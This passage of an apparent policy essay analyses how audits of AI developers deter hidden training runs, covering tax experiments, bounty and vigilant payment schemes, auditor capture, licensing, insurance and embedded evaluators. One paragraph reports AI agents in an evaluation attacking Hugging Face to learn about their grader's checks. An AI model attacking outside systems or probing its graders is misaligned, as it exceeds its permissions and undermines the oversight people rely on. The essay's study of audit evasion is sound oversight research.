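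The large effect in the first group may also be partly chance. The same three researchers published a second experiment that year with a very similar set-up. With nothing uncertain, its participants declared 33.2 per cent of their income without a shared return and 37.4 per cent with one. The 37.4 per cent is 18 points lower than in the first experiment under nearly the same conditions, which makes a difference of 22 points between sessions less striking. The second experiment also tested known audit rates of 2 and 6 per cent, which produced compliance of 32.1 and 36.5 per cent, both lower than under the uncertain mixture of those rates.

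Two smaller studies from 1982 in the same survey suggest some limits. Friedland gave 13 law students either precise or vague information about the chance of an audit. Vagueness raised the share of income they declared from 79 to 83 per cent when fines were low, but made almost no difference when fines were high. Spicer and Thomas told some of their 54 students the exact audit rates, told others only that the rates were "low", "medium" or "high", and told the rest nothing. More frequent audits significantly reduced the percentage of tax evaded only among students who knew the exact rates. If developers behave similarly, a regulator that improves its auditors will get less deterrence from the improvement if it stays vague about how good they are.

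The experiment closest to full disclosure is in Alm and McKee's *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*. They told some participants that they would be audited and others that they would not, and announced how much undeclared income an audit would uncover. Those who expected an audit declared more, those who knew they would not be audited declared less, and overall compliance fell. More effective audits improved compliance only among people who expected one. This matches the running example at a belief of 0.5, where disclosure frees developers with weak auditors to conceal.

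Warnings to real taxpayers have had mixed effects. In 1994, Minnesota wrote to roughly 2,000 people that it would "closely examine" their next tax returns. Alm and McKee report that people with low and middle incomes then declared more, but those with high incomes declared less.

In theory, too, the effect depends on how people think about unknown odds. *Optimism, Pessimism, Audit Uncertainty, and Tax Compliance* (2017) finds that tax revenue tends to rise as the chance of an audit becomes more uncertain, though this varies with taxpayers' pessimism. Other experiments, including *Uncertain Penalties and Compliance* (Caffera, Chávez and Luengo, 2014), study uncertainty about the penalty. None of the tax experiments described here tests uncertainty about an auditor's skill, and students risking a few dollars are a poor guide to how a company would behave with millions at stake. The experiments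 support the claim that vagueness can deter cheating, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

Uncertainty about checks may provoke violations. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking part in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents suspected that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and most of those that attacked were looking for information about it. The model treats the agents as a large population responding to shared conditions, and no agent attacks unless it considers such a check sufficiently likely. Graber advises against announcing that there will be no checks and recommends keeping records that the agents cannot alter. The model is about AI agents, not companies, but a developer that fears a competent auditor may likewise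 be tempted to tamper with its records instead of complying.

### Objections to secrecy

Secrecy works less well when developers can learn from experience. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that in the basic economic model of tax evasion, taxpayers learn nothing from an audit because they already know the odds. If they are unsure of the odds, an audit can change their expectations. Developers who escape detection learn in the same way, which raises a patient developer's cutoff belief from 0.4 for one audit to about 0.54 for three and 0.8 for an unlimited number. The table applies the formula for the best list to these cutoffs and shows how many developers in 100 comply from the start.

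| Audits the developer expects | Belief | Silence | Full disclosure | Best partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Three | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 93 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 62 |
| One | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 37 |
| No limit | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 25 |

Full disclosure remains effective because developers have nothing left to learn about the auditors' competence. Complete silence at a belief of 0.5, which looked ideal for a single audit, becomes the worst policy once developers expect three audits. Partial disclosure is still the best policy on these figures, but by a smaller margin, and a regulator that misjudged the developers' patience could easily approve too many weak auditors and lose the whole advantage.

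Secrecy can also mislead the public. The best list for a single audit contains 30 weak auditors and 20 competent ones. A developer that has studied the exam will understand this, but an investor or a journalist may take a place on the list as proof of competence. The temptation to mislead is greatest when auditors have a better reputation than they deserve. If developers believe that 50 per cent of auditors are competent and only 20 per cent are, publishing the true figure reduces compliance from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. Publishing helps when auditors are better than their reputation. If developers believe that 20 per cent are competent and 80 per cent are, it raises compliance from zero to 80 per cent.

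An auditor's false reputation for competence offers no protection against mistakes. If a developer breaks a safety rule without realising it, fear of the auditor cannot prevent the violation, and a weak auditor has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. People who believe the auditor is competent will also have little reason to look for the violation themselves.

Secrecy also hides weak auditors from those who could replace them. If full disclosure led to half the weak auditors being replaced or retrained, compliance at an initial belief of 0.2 would rise from 20 developers in 100 to 60, compared with 50 under the best list. The two policies would produce equal compliance if 37.5 per cent of the weak auditors improved. A regulator that already knows the test results could instead dismiss weak auditors privately and keep the list for the rest. But if it cannot dismiss them, or does not want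 to admit that it licensed them, nobody else has the information to press for a change. Publication would also give auditors a reason to invest in detection.

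## Why auditors invest in detection, or do not

In the games so far, an auditor is either competent or weak from the start, but in practice auditors largely choose how competent to be. To be competent, an audit firm has to hire specialists and update its tools as developers change their methods. The firm will pay for this only if being competent brings in more money than it costs.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an auditor's decision whether to invest in detection. Its setting resembles the one proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), where a government sets safety targets and AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A competent auditor detects unsafe development with probability 0.6 and makes 1 unit less profit than a weak one, which detects nothing. The government can't tell which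 auditors are competent, but the companies find out before they decide how to behave. A company may be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its auditor is competent. An unsafe company neglects safety precautions altogether, and the model has no separate decision about whether to conceal this.

### The race between companies

The companies compete in pairs for a large prize, under rules taken mostly from an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A safe company needs W rounds of work to win the prize B, and its precautions cost 1 per round. An unsafe company saves that cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p_r it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two companies that move at the same speed have equal chances of winning. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company must slow to half the safe speed, which leaves it a one-in-three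 chance of beating a safe rival.

In the main example, B/W is 100, s is 1.5 and p_r is 0.6. An unsafe company with a safe rival and a weak auditor wins 150 per round because it finishes early, but it keeps these winnings only 40 per cent of the time, so its average payoff is 60 per round. The table gives all the average payoffs.

| Company | Rival | Payoff under a weak auditor | Payoff under a competent auditor |
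|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 25 |

Under a weak auditor, each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer 49 each to 30 each. Under a competent auditor, safety is always the better choice. (The payoff table in *Both eyes open* leaves the speed factor s out of the case where an unsafe company meets a safe one. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, include it when they restate the race, and the figures above do too.)

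Han and colleagues call the range of risks that produces this conflict the dilemma zone. When the prize is large and close, a pair of safe companies does better than a pair of unsafe ones if:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

However, without auditors, companies that copy whatever pays best become safe only if:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

At the second threshold, safety and recklessness have the same expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to choose either. When s is 1.5, the dilemma zone covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78, which includes the example's risk of 0.6.

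The web version of *Both eyes open* prints both inequalities the wrong way round. It states that society prefers safety when p, the chance of avoiding disaster, is above 1/s, and that companies choose safety when p is above 1/(3s). Both conditions should read "below". In the paper's example, p is 0.4, 1/s is 0.67 and 1/(3s) is 0.22, so the printed conditions would mean that companies choose safety although society prefers them to take risks. The paper places this example in the dilemma zone, where companies take risks although society prefers safety. The error doesn't affect the simulations, whose results match the correct thresholds.

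### Learning by imitation

In Bova and colleagues' model, auditors and companies copy their peers rather than work out their best strategies in advance. A randomly chosen player looks at a random peer and may adopt that peer's strategy. The higher the peer's payoff, the more likely the player is to copy it. If the peer's payoff is one standard deviation higher than the player's, the chance of copying is at least 90 per cent.

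Players very rarely try a new behaviour, and each one either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next appears. All auditors therefore behave alike nearly all the time, and so do all companies. This leaves six combinations of auditor and company behaviour, and the model calculates the share of time the market spends in each.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may describe small firms better than large ones, because large companies plan further ahead. The researchers also solve the game for players who reason perfectly. The two methods give matching results for bounties but somewhat different results for the scheme the paper recommends.

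### Bounties

A flat payment to every auditor has no effect on investment, since weak auditors receive it too. The government has to pay for something it can observe, such as by offering a bounty, g, for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Bova and colleagues called these bounties "Bounty Incentives" in their 2023 preprint and renamed them "Adversarial Incentives" for publication.

Under the alternative, called a vigilant payment, every auditor receives g, but the government takes it back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. The table compares the auditors' profits under both schemes when g is 1.2.

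| How companies behave | Bounty: competent auditor | Bounty: weak auditor | Vigilant: competent auditor | Vigilant: weak auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a competent auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 is too small, because a competent auditor facing unsafe companies expects to collect only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, less than the 1 that competence costs. A larger bounty also fails. If it is 3, a competent auditor makes a profit of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 while companies are unsafe, so auditors invest. The companies see this and become safe. The auditors then have nobody to catch and lose 1 each, so they stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Once companies have learned to be safe only under competent auditors, no bounty makes competence worthwhile, because a competent auditor never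 meets an unsafe company.

In the simulations, bounties have almost no effect on anyone. Auditors remain weak, and companies behave as they would without auditors.

*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* quotes the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who in 1974 described two ways to motivate enforcers, penalising weak enforcement and rewarding success. Their well-known recommendation was to reward success. That works if offenders can't see how good the enforcer is, but in this model the companies can see how good the auditor is and adjust.

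Bounties also give an auditor with no other income a reason to exaggerate violations, especially when companies are behaving well. A reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors win future work mainly by exposing violations. Bug bounties for security flaws have been successful, but the companies that pay them want to know about the flaws and face little punishment for having them. Bova and colleagues expect the problems of bounties to return if a regulator starts to penalise companies for what bug hunters find.

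### Vigilant payments

Vigilant payments succeed because they reward auditors for deterring violations as well as for catching them. If companies are safe only under competent auditors, a competent auditor keeps its payment and a weak one loses it. Writing p_W for the weak auditor's detection probability, competence pays if:

g > 1 / (1 − p_W²)

If weak auditors detect no violations (p_W = 0), the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of competence, so 1.2 is enough. If they detect 10 per cent, as in the running example, the minimum payment is still only about 1.01.

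Under this scheme, competent auditors become common in the dilemma zone, and unsafe behaviour declines but doesn't disappear. While all auditors are competent, a company that is always safe earns the same as one that is safe only under competent auditors, so companies can drift into being always safe by chance. Weak auditors then keep their payments too, and earn 1.2, while competent auditors earn 0.2. Auditors therefore stop investing, and unsafe behaviour returns. The market recovers only when companies again make their behaviour depend on the auditor. Perfectly rational players would avoid this cycle, because every auditor in the dilemma zone would foresee the companies' response and invest.

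Recovery is slow if companies have come to always act unsafely. A competent auditor then loses 0.57 on average, because it often misses violations and has to return its payment.

Mixing the two schemes weakens vigilant payments. Bova and colleagues report that giving even 20 per cent of the money as bounties "completely destabilises" the market, while 10 per cent does little harm. The payoffs suggest this is because a 20 per cent share reduces the vigilant part of the payment to 0.96, less than the cost of competence. A 10 per cent share leaves 1.08, which still covers that cost. A larger budget should therefore allow a larger share of bounties.

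In the simulations, an extra penalty for auditors who negligently miss a danger can almost eliminate weak auditing. It might also drive out competent auditors, who miss 40 per cent of violations in this example. They would need some way to show they had done their best.

### Risk, overregulation and welfare

Competent auditors can also do harm in this model. Outside the dilemma zone, when the risk of disaster is low and speed is valuable, companies that ignore precautions produce more total benefit than safe ones, so an auditor who slows them down reduces welfare. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation.

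In the paper's example, a detection probability of about 0.6 works best. Companies then choose safety once the risk reaches about 0.4, rather than 0.78, which is close to the 0.33 at which society starts to prefer safety. With a much higher detection probability, companies would choose safety even when society preferred them to take risks.

The size of the payment involves a similar trade-off. Expected welfare jumps when g rises above 1, because auditors then gain from being competent if companies respond to competence. If g is much higher, welfare falls again, because auditors stay competent even where companies are unsafe regardless, and they slow development that society would prefer not to slow.

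Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government inspectorate that has the same detection probability. The inspectorate removes all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, whereas private auditors leave some. But it causes far more overregulation, because it pursues companies outside the zone, where private auditors mostly don't invest. The comparison depends on the inspectorate being unable to adjust its effort, and a government that could recognise low-risk cases would do better than the one in the model.

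The definition of welfare matters even more. In the basic model, social welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs, so a disaster harms only the company that causes it. The paper gives a purely illustrative case for large language models of the GPT-4 generation, with a disaster risk of about 50 per cent and a speed advantage of about 4. By the formula above, society would then prefer safety only if the risk exceeded 75 per cent, so auditing would mainly hold back useful progress. But few people outside the company would accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster in exchange for that speed.

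When Bova and colleagues include harm to outsiders equal to 20 per cent of the benefits of early AI, auditing improves welfare considerably more. Once such harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments are justified. It also helps if a disaster would hurt every company in the market, because companies then have more reason of their own to avoid one and are easier for auditors to deter.

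Vigilant payments also work less well when there are few companies. In simulations with only 10 companies, behaviour becomes more erratic and fewer auditors invest in the dilemma zone. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 has no effect. The limitation on companies matters because there are few leading AI developers.

### Finding out what the auditor missed

To withdraw a payment, the government has to discover that an auditor missed something. Bova and colleagues accept that it must monitor the companies itself and keep track of AI incidents, but their payoffs assume that it discovers every miss. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability d, and that companies are safe only under competent auditors. A weak auditor then keeps its payment with probability 1 − d, and competence pays only if:

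d × g > 1

If the government learns of half the misses, the payment must exceed 2, and if it learns of one in ten, the payment must exceed 10. This extension and its figures are not in the paper. The government would probably learn of only a small share of missed training runs, because a hidden run that causes no visible incident may never come to light. If the government could find every hidden run itself, it would have little need for auditors.

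Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, examine how a supervisor should look for such misses. They compare two systems the United States has used to supervise auditors of company accounts. Accounting firms mainly reviewed each other's work until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a public inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

In the model, an auditor chooses how hard to work, which nobody can observe. If the auditor approves a bad project, the supervisor may check the approval and penalise the auditor. The harder the auditor works, the less likely it is to approve a bad project, and its effort rises in proportion to both the chance of a check and the size of the penalty.

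Gao and colleagues treat peer review as informed judgement, in which the supervisor gets a private hint about whether the project is bad and then decides how thoroughly to check. They treat public inspection as commitment, in which the supervisor gets no hint but announces the level of checking beforehand. As in the inspection game, commitment stops the supervisor from skimping on checks when it expects good behaviour.

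For example, let the auditor's penalty be 0.8 times its cost parameter, and let the loss from a bad project be 0.8 times the supervisor's cost parameter. With neither a hint nor commitment, the supervisor's checks expose a wrong approval 37 per cent of the time, and the auditor catches 15 per cent of bad projects. Commitment raises these figures to 48 and 19 per cent. A supervisor with a perfect hint but no commitment exposes 80 per cent of wrong approvals, which induces the auditor to catch 32 per cent of bad projects. (The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern follows from the model.)

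Gao and colleagues conclude that using hints to decide what to check is better than committing to a policy in advance if and only if the hints are good enough. They also conclude that higher checking costs favour commitment. An AI regulator with well-placed whistleblowers might therefore keep its discretion about which audits to repeat, while one with few leads would do better to announce in advance that it will repeat a fixed share.

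Another approach is to plant violations for auditors to find. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) designs a contract that makes a monitor answerable for monitoring even when its observations are private and costly. The contract occasionally arranges a violation in secret and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Suppose a regulator, with the developers' cooperation, plants a hidden run in one audit out of ten. A competent auditor finds it with probability 0.6 and a weak one never does, so a reward of more than about 17 covers the extra cost of competence. The regulator would spend an average of about 1 per audit, the same as that extra cost.

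Planted violations remove the main weakness of bounties, because competent auditors earn more even if every company behaves perfectly. Planting works only if auditors can't tell a planted run from a real one, which may be hard to achieve without interrupting real work. An auditor might also become good only at finding the kinds of run that regulators tend to plant.

### If companies cannot see the auditor's quality

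Vigilant payments rely on companies knowing how good their auditor is before they choose how to behave. Bova and colleagues don't analyse the case in which companies lack this knowledge, but it can be derived from their payoffs, as follows.

If companies can't see quality, they can't be safe only under competent auditors, so the last row of the auditors' profit table no longer applies. In both remaining rows, the weak auditor earns more when the payment is 1.2. It gets 1.2 instead of 0.2 if companies are safe, and 0 instead of −0.57 if they are unsafe. In general, a competent auditor's profit minus a weak auditor's is:

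−1 if companies are safe

−1 + 0.36 × g if companies are unsafe

No auditor gains from becoming competent unless the payment exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8. At a payment of 1.2, all auditors stay weak. Companies that understand the scheme can predict this, so they behave unsafely.

The 0.36 is 0.6 squared, which implies that an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both companies in a race. If it had to catch only one, the cutoff would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The paper's appendix seems to fit this second cutoff better, since it reports that a payment of 2 encourages competence even when companies are unsafe, whereas under the published payoffs a competent auditor paid 2 would lose 0.28. Both cutoffs are well above 1.2.

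Even above the cutoff, investing in competence is unprofitable when companies are safe. If each auditor examines one company and a share q of companies is unsafe, the investment is profitable only when 0.6 × g × q is greater than 1. When the payment g is 5, at least a third of companies must be unsafe for auditors to invest, and when it is 10, at least a sixth. A company that can't see its auditor's quality is safe only if it thinks the auditor is at least about 70 per cent likely to be competent. At a payment of 5, the equilibrium has roughly 70 per cent competent auditors and a third of companies unsafe. This has the same structure as the inspection game, with investment in skill replacing the decision to inspect.

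A bounty of the same size would have the same effect in this one-company case. The schemes differ only in that a vigilant payment also rewards auditors whose companies are safe. When auditor quality is hidden, weak and competent auditors collect that reward equally often. The bounty is cheaper because the government pays only for catches. The advantage of vigilant payments therefore comes entirely from companies responding to the auditor quality they see.

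Whether the auditor moves first may also explain why the literature disagrees about rewarding enforcers. In the solver-and-auditor game of Agarwal and colleagues, both sides move at the same time. If an audit costs 1 and false alarms carry no penalty, raising the reward for a catch from 2 to 10 increases the solver's equilibrium rate of good behaviour from 50 to 90 per cent. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, lets the inspector move first and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. AI auditing could resemble either game, depending on how much developers know about their auditors when they act.

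### Partly visible quality

Developers will usually know something about an auditor from its staff, its past questions or its response to small breaches. Suppose that both companies in a race learn the auditor's quality with some probability, and otherwise behave as companies do by default. The table shows how high that probability must be for the auditor to benefit from being competent, using the published payoffs and assuming that the government discovers every miss.

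| Vigilant payment | If uninformed companies are unsafe | If uninformed companies are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 83% |
| 2 | 22% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% |

A larger payment can make up for poor visibility, but it increases overregulation. The last column also shows that auditors have less reason to invest when companies fear them by default, because a weak auditor whose companies are safe anyway collects its full payment without investing.

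This complicates the case for keeping auditors' quality secret. In the running example, secrecy made every developer comply when half the auditors were competent. But with every developer complying and a vigilant payment of 1.2, weak auditors would earn 1.2 and competent ones 0.2. The competent auditors would let their expensive staff go, and developers would start to conceal once they suspected this.

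Publishing every auditor's quality reverses the incentive. A weak auditor's developer now conceals, so the auditor loses its payment and would do better to become competent. But auditors need time to hire and train people, and until then half the developers know they can safely hide a run. A regulator could shorten this period by announcing the publication date well in advance, so that weak auditors can improve first. It would still have to set the payment correctly. If competence turned out to cost 1.3 instead of 1, a payment of 1.2 would be too low to make weak auditors improve, and their developers would go on concealing for as long as auditors' quality was public.

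## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

For vigilant payments, Bova and colleagues assume that the government pays auditors and that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. Most existing rules for AI audits let the developer choose its auditor and pay the fee. A developer that plans to hide an unsafe run will then hire whichever auditor seems least likely to find or report it, so the auditors who examine these developers are worse than average.

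Suppose two firms, A and B, offer audits. Based on the firms' staff and past work, developers think A is competent with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In the running example, a competent auditor detects concealment with probability 0.6 and an incompetent one with probability 0.1, so the overall chance of detection is 0.45 under A and 0.25 under B. Concealment still gains 30 and the penalty is still 100, so a developer who conceals loses 15 on average under A and gains 5 under B.

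| How a developer gets its auditor | Developers in 100 who conceal | Hidden runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses | 100 | 75 |
| Random draw, announced before the run | 50 | About 38 |
| Random draw, announced after the run | 0 | 0 |

The average detection probability across the two firms is 0.35 throughout. A developer that learns who will examine it only after the run faces that average and complies. As with secrecy about auditors' types, this works only if the average is high enough. If developers put the probability of competence at 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, average detection is 0.25. All developers would then conceal if the draw came late, while an early draw would deter the half that got A.

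Developers can shop for a weak auditor more easily when there are more audit firms. If each firm has an even chance of being weak and developers can tell which ones are, a developer has a 75 per cent chance of finding a weak firm among two and a 97 per cent chance among five.

### How hiring affects motivation

Suppose that 40 of 100 developers want to conceal something and hire B, the weaker auditor, while the other 60 are honest and split evenly between A and B. B then has 70 clients and A has 30. If A looked no better than B, it could expect 50 clients, so being visibly better loses it 20 clients, and it also has to pay its specialists.

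Outsiders could in principle use a developer's choice of auditor as evidence. In this example, the probability that a developer is concealing something rises from 40 to 57 per cent if it hires B. If customers and regulators reacted to this, honest developers would move to A, and any developer still using B would look guilty. But outsiders can only react this way if they know which auditor is weak, and they usually know less about auditors than developers do.

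A guilty developer may prefer a skilled auditor who keeps quiet to one who can't find anything, since a clean report from a respected firm is more convincing. The auditor can have a reason to keep quiet even if the contract doesn't tie the fee to the findings. Suppose the fee is 2 a year and a satisfied client normally stays for five more years. An auditor who reports a hidden run and loses the client then loses 10 in future fees. Several of the laws below forbid fees that depend on the audit's findings, but none of them stops a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

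### When the informed party orders the check

There is an economic argument for letting the developer commission the audit. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) asks whether the seller of a product, who knows its quality, or the buyer, who doesn't, should order an independent check. It assumes that the certifier always discovers the true quality and cannot be bribed.

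Suppose half the products in a market are good. A good product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to make, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most their average value of 60, so sellers of good products stay out of the market.

If it is sellers who order certificates, only those with good products have a reason to do so. They sell at 100 and can pay the certifier up to 30 of that, while the others sell at 20 without a certificate. This is a signalling game in which the certificate reveals the seller's type.

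If buyers order the certification, the game becomes an inspection game. Suppose sellers of good products ask 80, and some sellers of bad products ask 80 too. In equilibrium, buyers check three-quarters of the products offered at that price, so a cheat gets 80 a quarter of the time, or 20 on average, which is no better than being honest. Cheating increases with the certifier's fee. About 7 per cent of sellers with bad products cheat when the fee is 4, and a third cheat when it is 15, the most that buyers would pay. The certifier earns more than four times as much at the higher fee, so it profits when buyers have good reason to be suspicious.

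Checks ordered by buyers also waste money on bad products. If a check reveals that a product priced at 80 is bad, the product goes unsold, although the buyer would have paid 20 for it. Stahl and Strausz conclude that the better-informed party should order the check, and that the certifier also earns more this way.

In AI audits, the developer corresponds to the seller, and a regulator or the public to the buyer. A law that requires every developer to hire an auditor removes the signal that a voluntary audit can send, because innocent and guilty developers must both buy one. Developers can still choose their auditor under such a law. The assumption that the certifier is honest matters even more. Stahl and Strausz present their result as a benchmark that sets aside capture, meaning the certifier's dependence on whoever hires it. They add that buyers may also want to capture certifiers, so letting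 buyers choose the certifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For example, a government that wants its national AI companies to look safe might prefer a lenient auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, worked with the state regulator on a two-year field experiment. The sample contained 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system while the rest kept the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

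- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants shortly after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose reports agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. If none of the accusations were false, auditors reported about one violator in eight, a detection probability of 0.12 before anyone decides whether to impose a penalty.

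The false reports clustered just below the legal limit. Errors from poor measurement would have fallen on both sides of the true value, so the clustering suggests that the auditors lacked motivation more than skill. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

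The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the reforms were introduced together. Assigning auditors at random without repeat checks would have freed them from the plants' influence but left them with little reason to work hard. Repeat checks alone would have exposed some false reports, but plants would have kept hiring the most obliging firms.

The Gujarat reform's result would be harder to reproduce in AI audits. A technician can return to a chimney a few days later and measure it again, but a second team looking for a hidden training run has to rely largely on records that the developer keeps. The Gujarat auditors also apparently knew how to measure pollution. If most AI auditors can't match chip hours to training jobs, assigning them at random will make them more independent without raising their detection probability much above 0.1.

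### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals would keep private auditors but have the state license them. The state would set safety goals, and licensed "independent verification organisations" would compete to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces these proposals to Hadfield's regulatory markets and to the policy writer Dean Ball's "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than developers do, that fixed rules soon become outdated, and that competing private verifiers would keep their standards current.

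In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it, the federal government would license and oversee the verifiers, and large developers would hire them. According to AI Frontiers, the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July and would have the verifiers report to federal overseers.

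LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers would then compete to please developers, which may conflict with high safety standards. If developers can tell licensed firms apart, a guilty developer hires the one least likely to detect its guilt, so a licence helps only as much as the weakest firm that can get one. For example, if five licensed firms have detection probabilities between 0.15 and 0.55, the guilty developer hires the firm at 0.15. This is one reason to require a minimum detection probability for a licence.

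Supporters could reply that a lenient verifier risks losing its licence. That threat works if the government discovers a fair share of the violations that verifiers miss, the same condition that limits vigilant payments.

### Insurers

LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that the organisation assessing the risk has its own money at stake. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want a competent auditor, even if its client would prefer a different one.

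For example, suppose a hidden run has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000, all of which the insurer must pay for. Each hidden run then costs the insurer 20 on average. If a competent auditor costs 1 more than a weak one, the insurer gains by hiring the competent one if that prevents more than one hidden run per 20 audits. If the law requires cover of only 100, the expected cost of a hidden run falls to 2, and the competent auditor has to prevent more than one per two audits. Insurance therefore gives the weakest incentive to hire a competent auditor where the possible disasters are largest, because the harm would far exceed any realistic limit on cover.

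Insurers often reserve the right to refuse a claim if the customer lied to them, which includes concealing a run. An insurer with this right has little reason to look for hidden runs, because it may not have to pay for the harm they cause. A law could prevent this by requiring insurers to pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

Developers would presumably still choose their insurer, and a guilty one would look for an insurer that asks few questions. In the example, an insurer whose clients hide five runs a year has a 36 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time it can undercut more careful competitors, because it spends less on audits and has not yet had to pay for a loss.

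### Public auditors

If a government body audits every developer, developers cannot choose their auditor. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing audit regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cyber security of nuclear plants. For each regime, they looked at who developed the test, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

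Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking the company's claims was expensive, and the audit required sensitive information. They were also more involved in concentrated markets. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in collecting the evidence, judging it, and judging the auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

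Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave governance and security audits, and tests that use a model only from outside, largely to private firms under public oversight. The government could appoint these firms from a pool, as in the Gujarat reform, but according to their expertise rather than at random. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work, and suggest funding it with public money and industry fees.

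This division does not settle who should search for hidden training runs. Checking how a company used its chips looks like a governance audit, which Stein and colleagues would mostly give to private firms. But the records are sensitive, checking them is expensive and the possible harm is severe, and by Stein and colleagues' criteria all three favour a public body. They also describe which arrangements governments have chosen in their case studies, but did not measure how effective the audits were.

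One disadvantage of a single public auditor in the signalling game is that, if developers share what they learn, one test violation can reveal its weakness to all of them. In the running example, every developer complies if the public auditor has an even chance of being competent, as they would with separate auditors of the same average quality. But a test violation against a separate auditor reveals only that auditor's weakness. If the public auditor is weak and developers share this information, all 100 can conceal, compared with the 50 who would have weak auditors under the separate arrangement.

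### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a training run instead of reconstructing it from records months later, so embedding mainly improves the chance of finding a violation.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and hold discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of run in the dropped isolation example. Goodfire will be partly a consultant,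 because it will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's list of materials also omits full accounts of computing power, which Brundage and colleagues consider necessary for finding undisclosed runs. Without them, an evaluator who studies one declared run in depth may learn nothing about another the company never mentioned.

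Apollo's terms also affect whether it can report what it finds. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee told Apollo that three weeks of a run were missing from the logs, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then have reason to suspect a problem but would not learn that the logs were incomplete.

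Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, which knows the dates. A developer planning to conceal a run could wait until such a team had left, unless another team replaced it.

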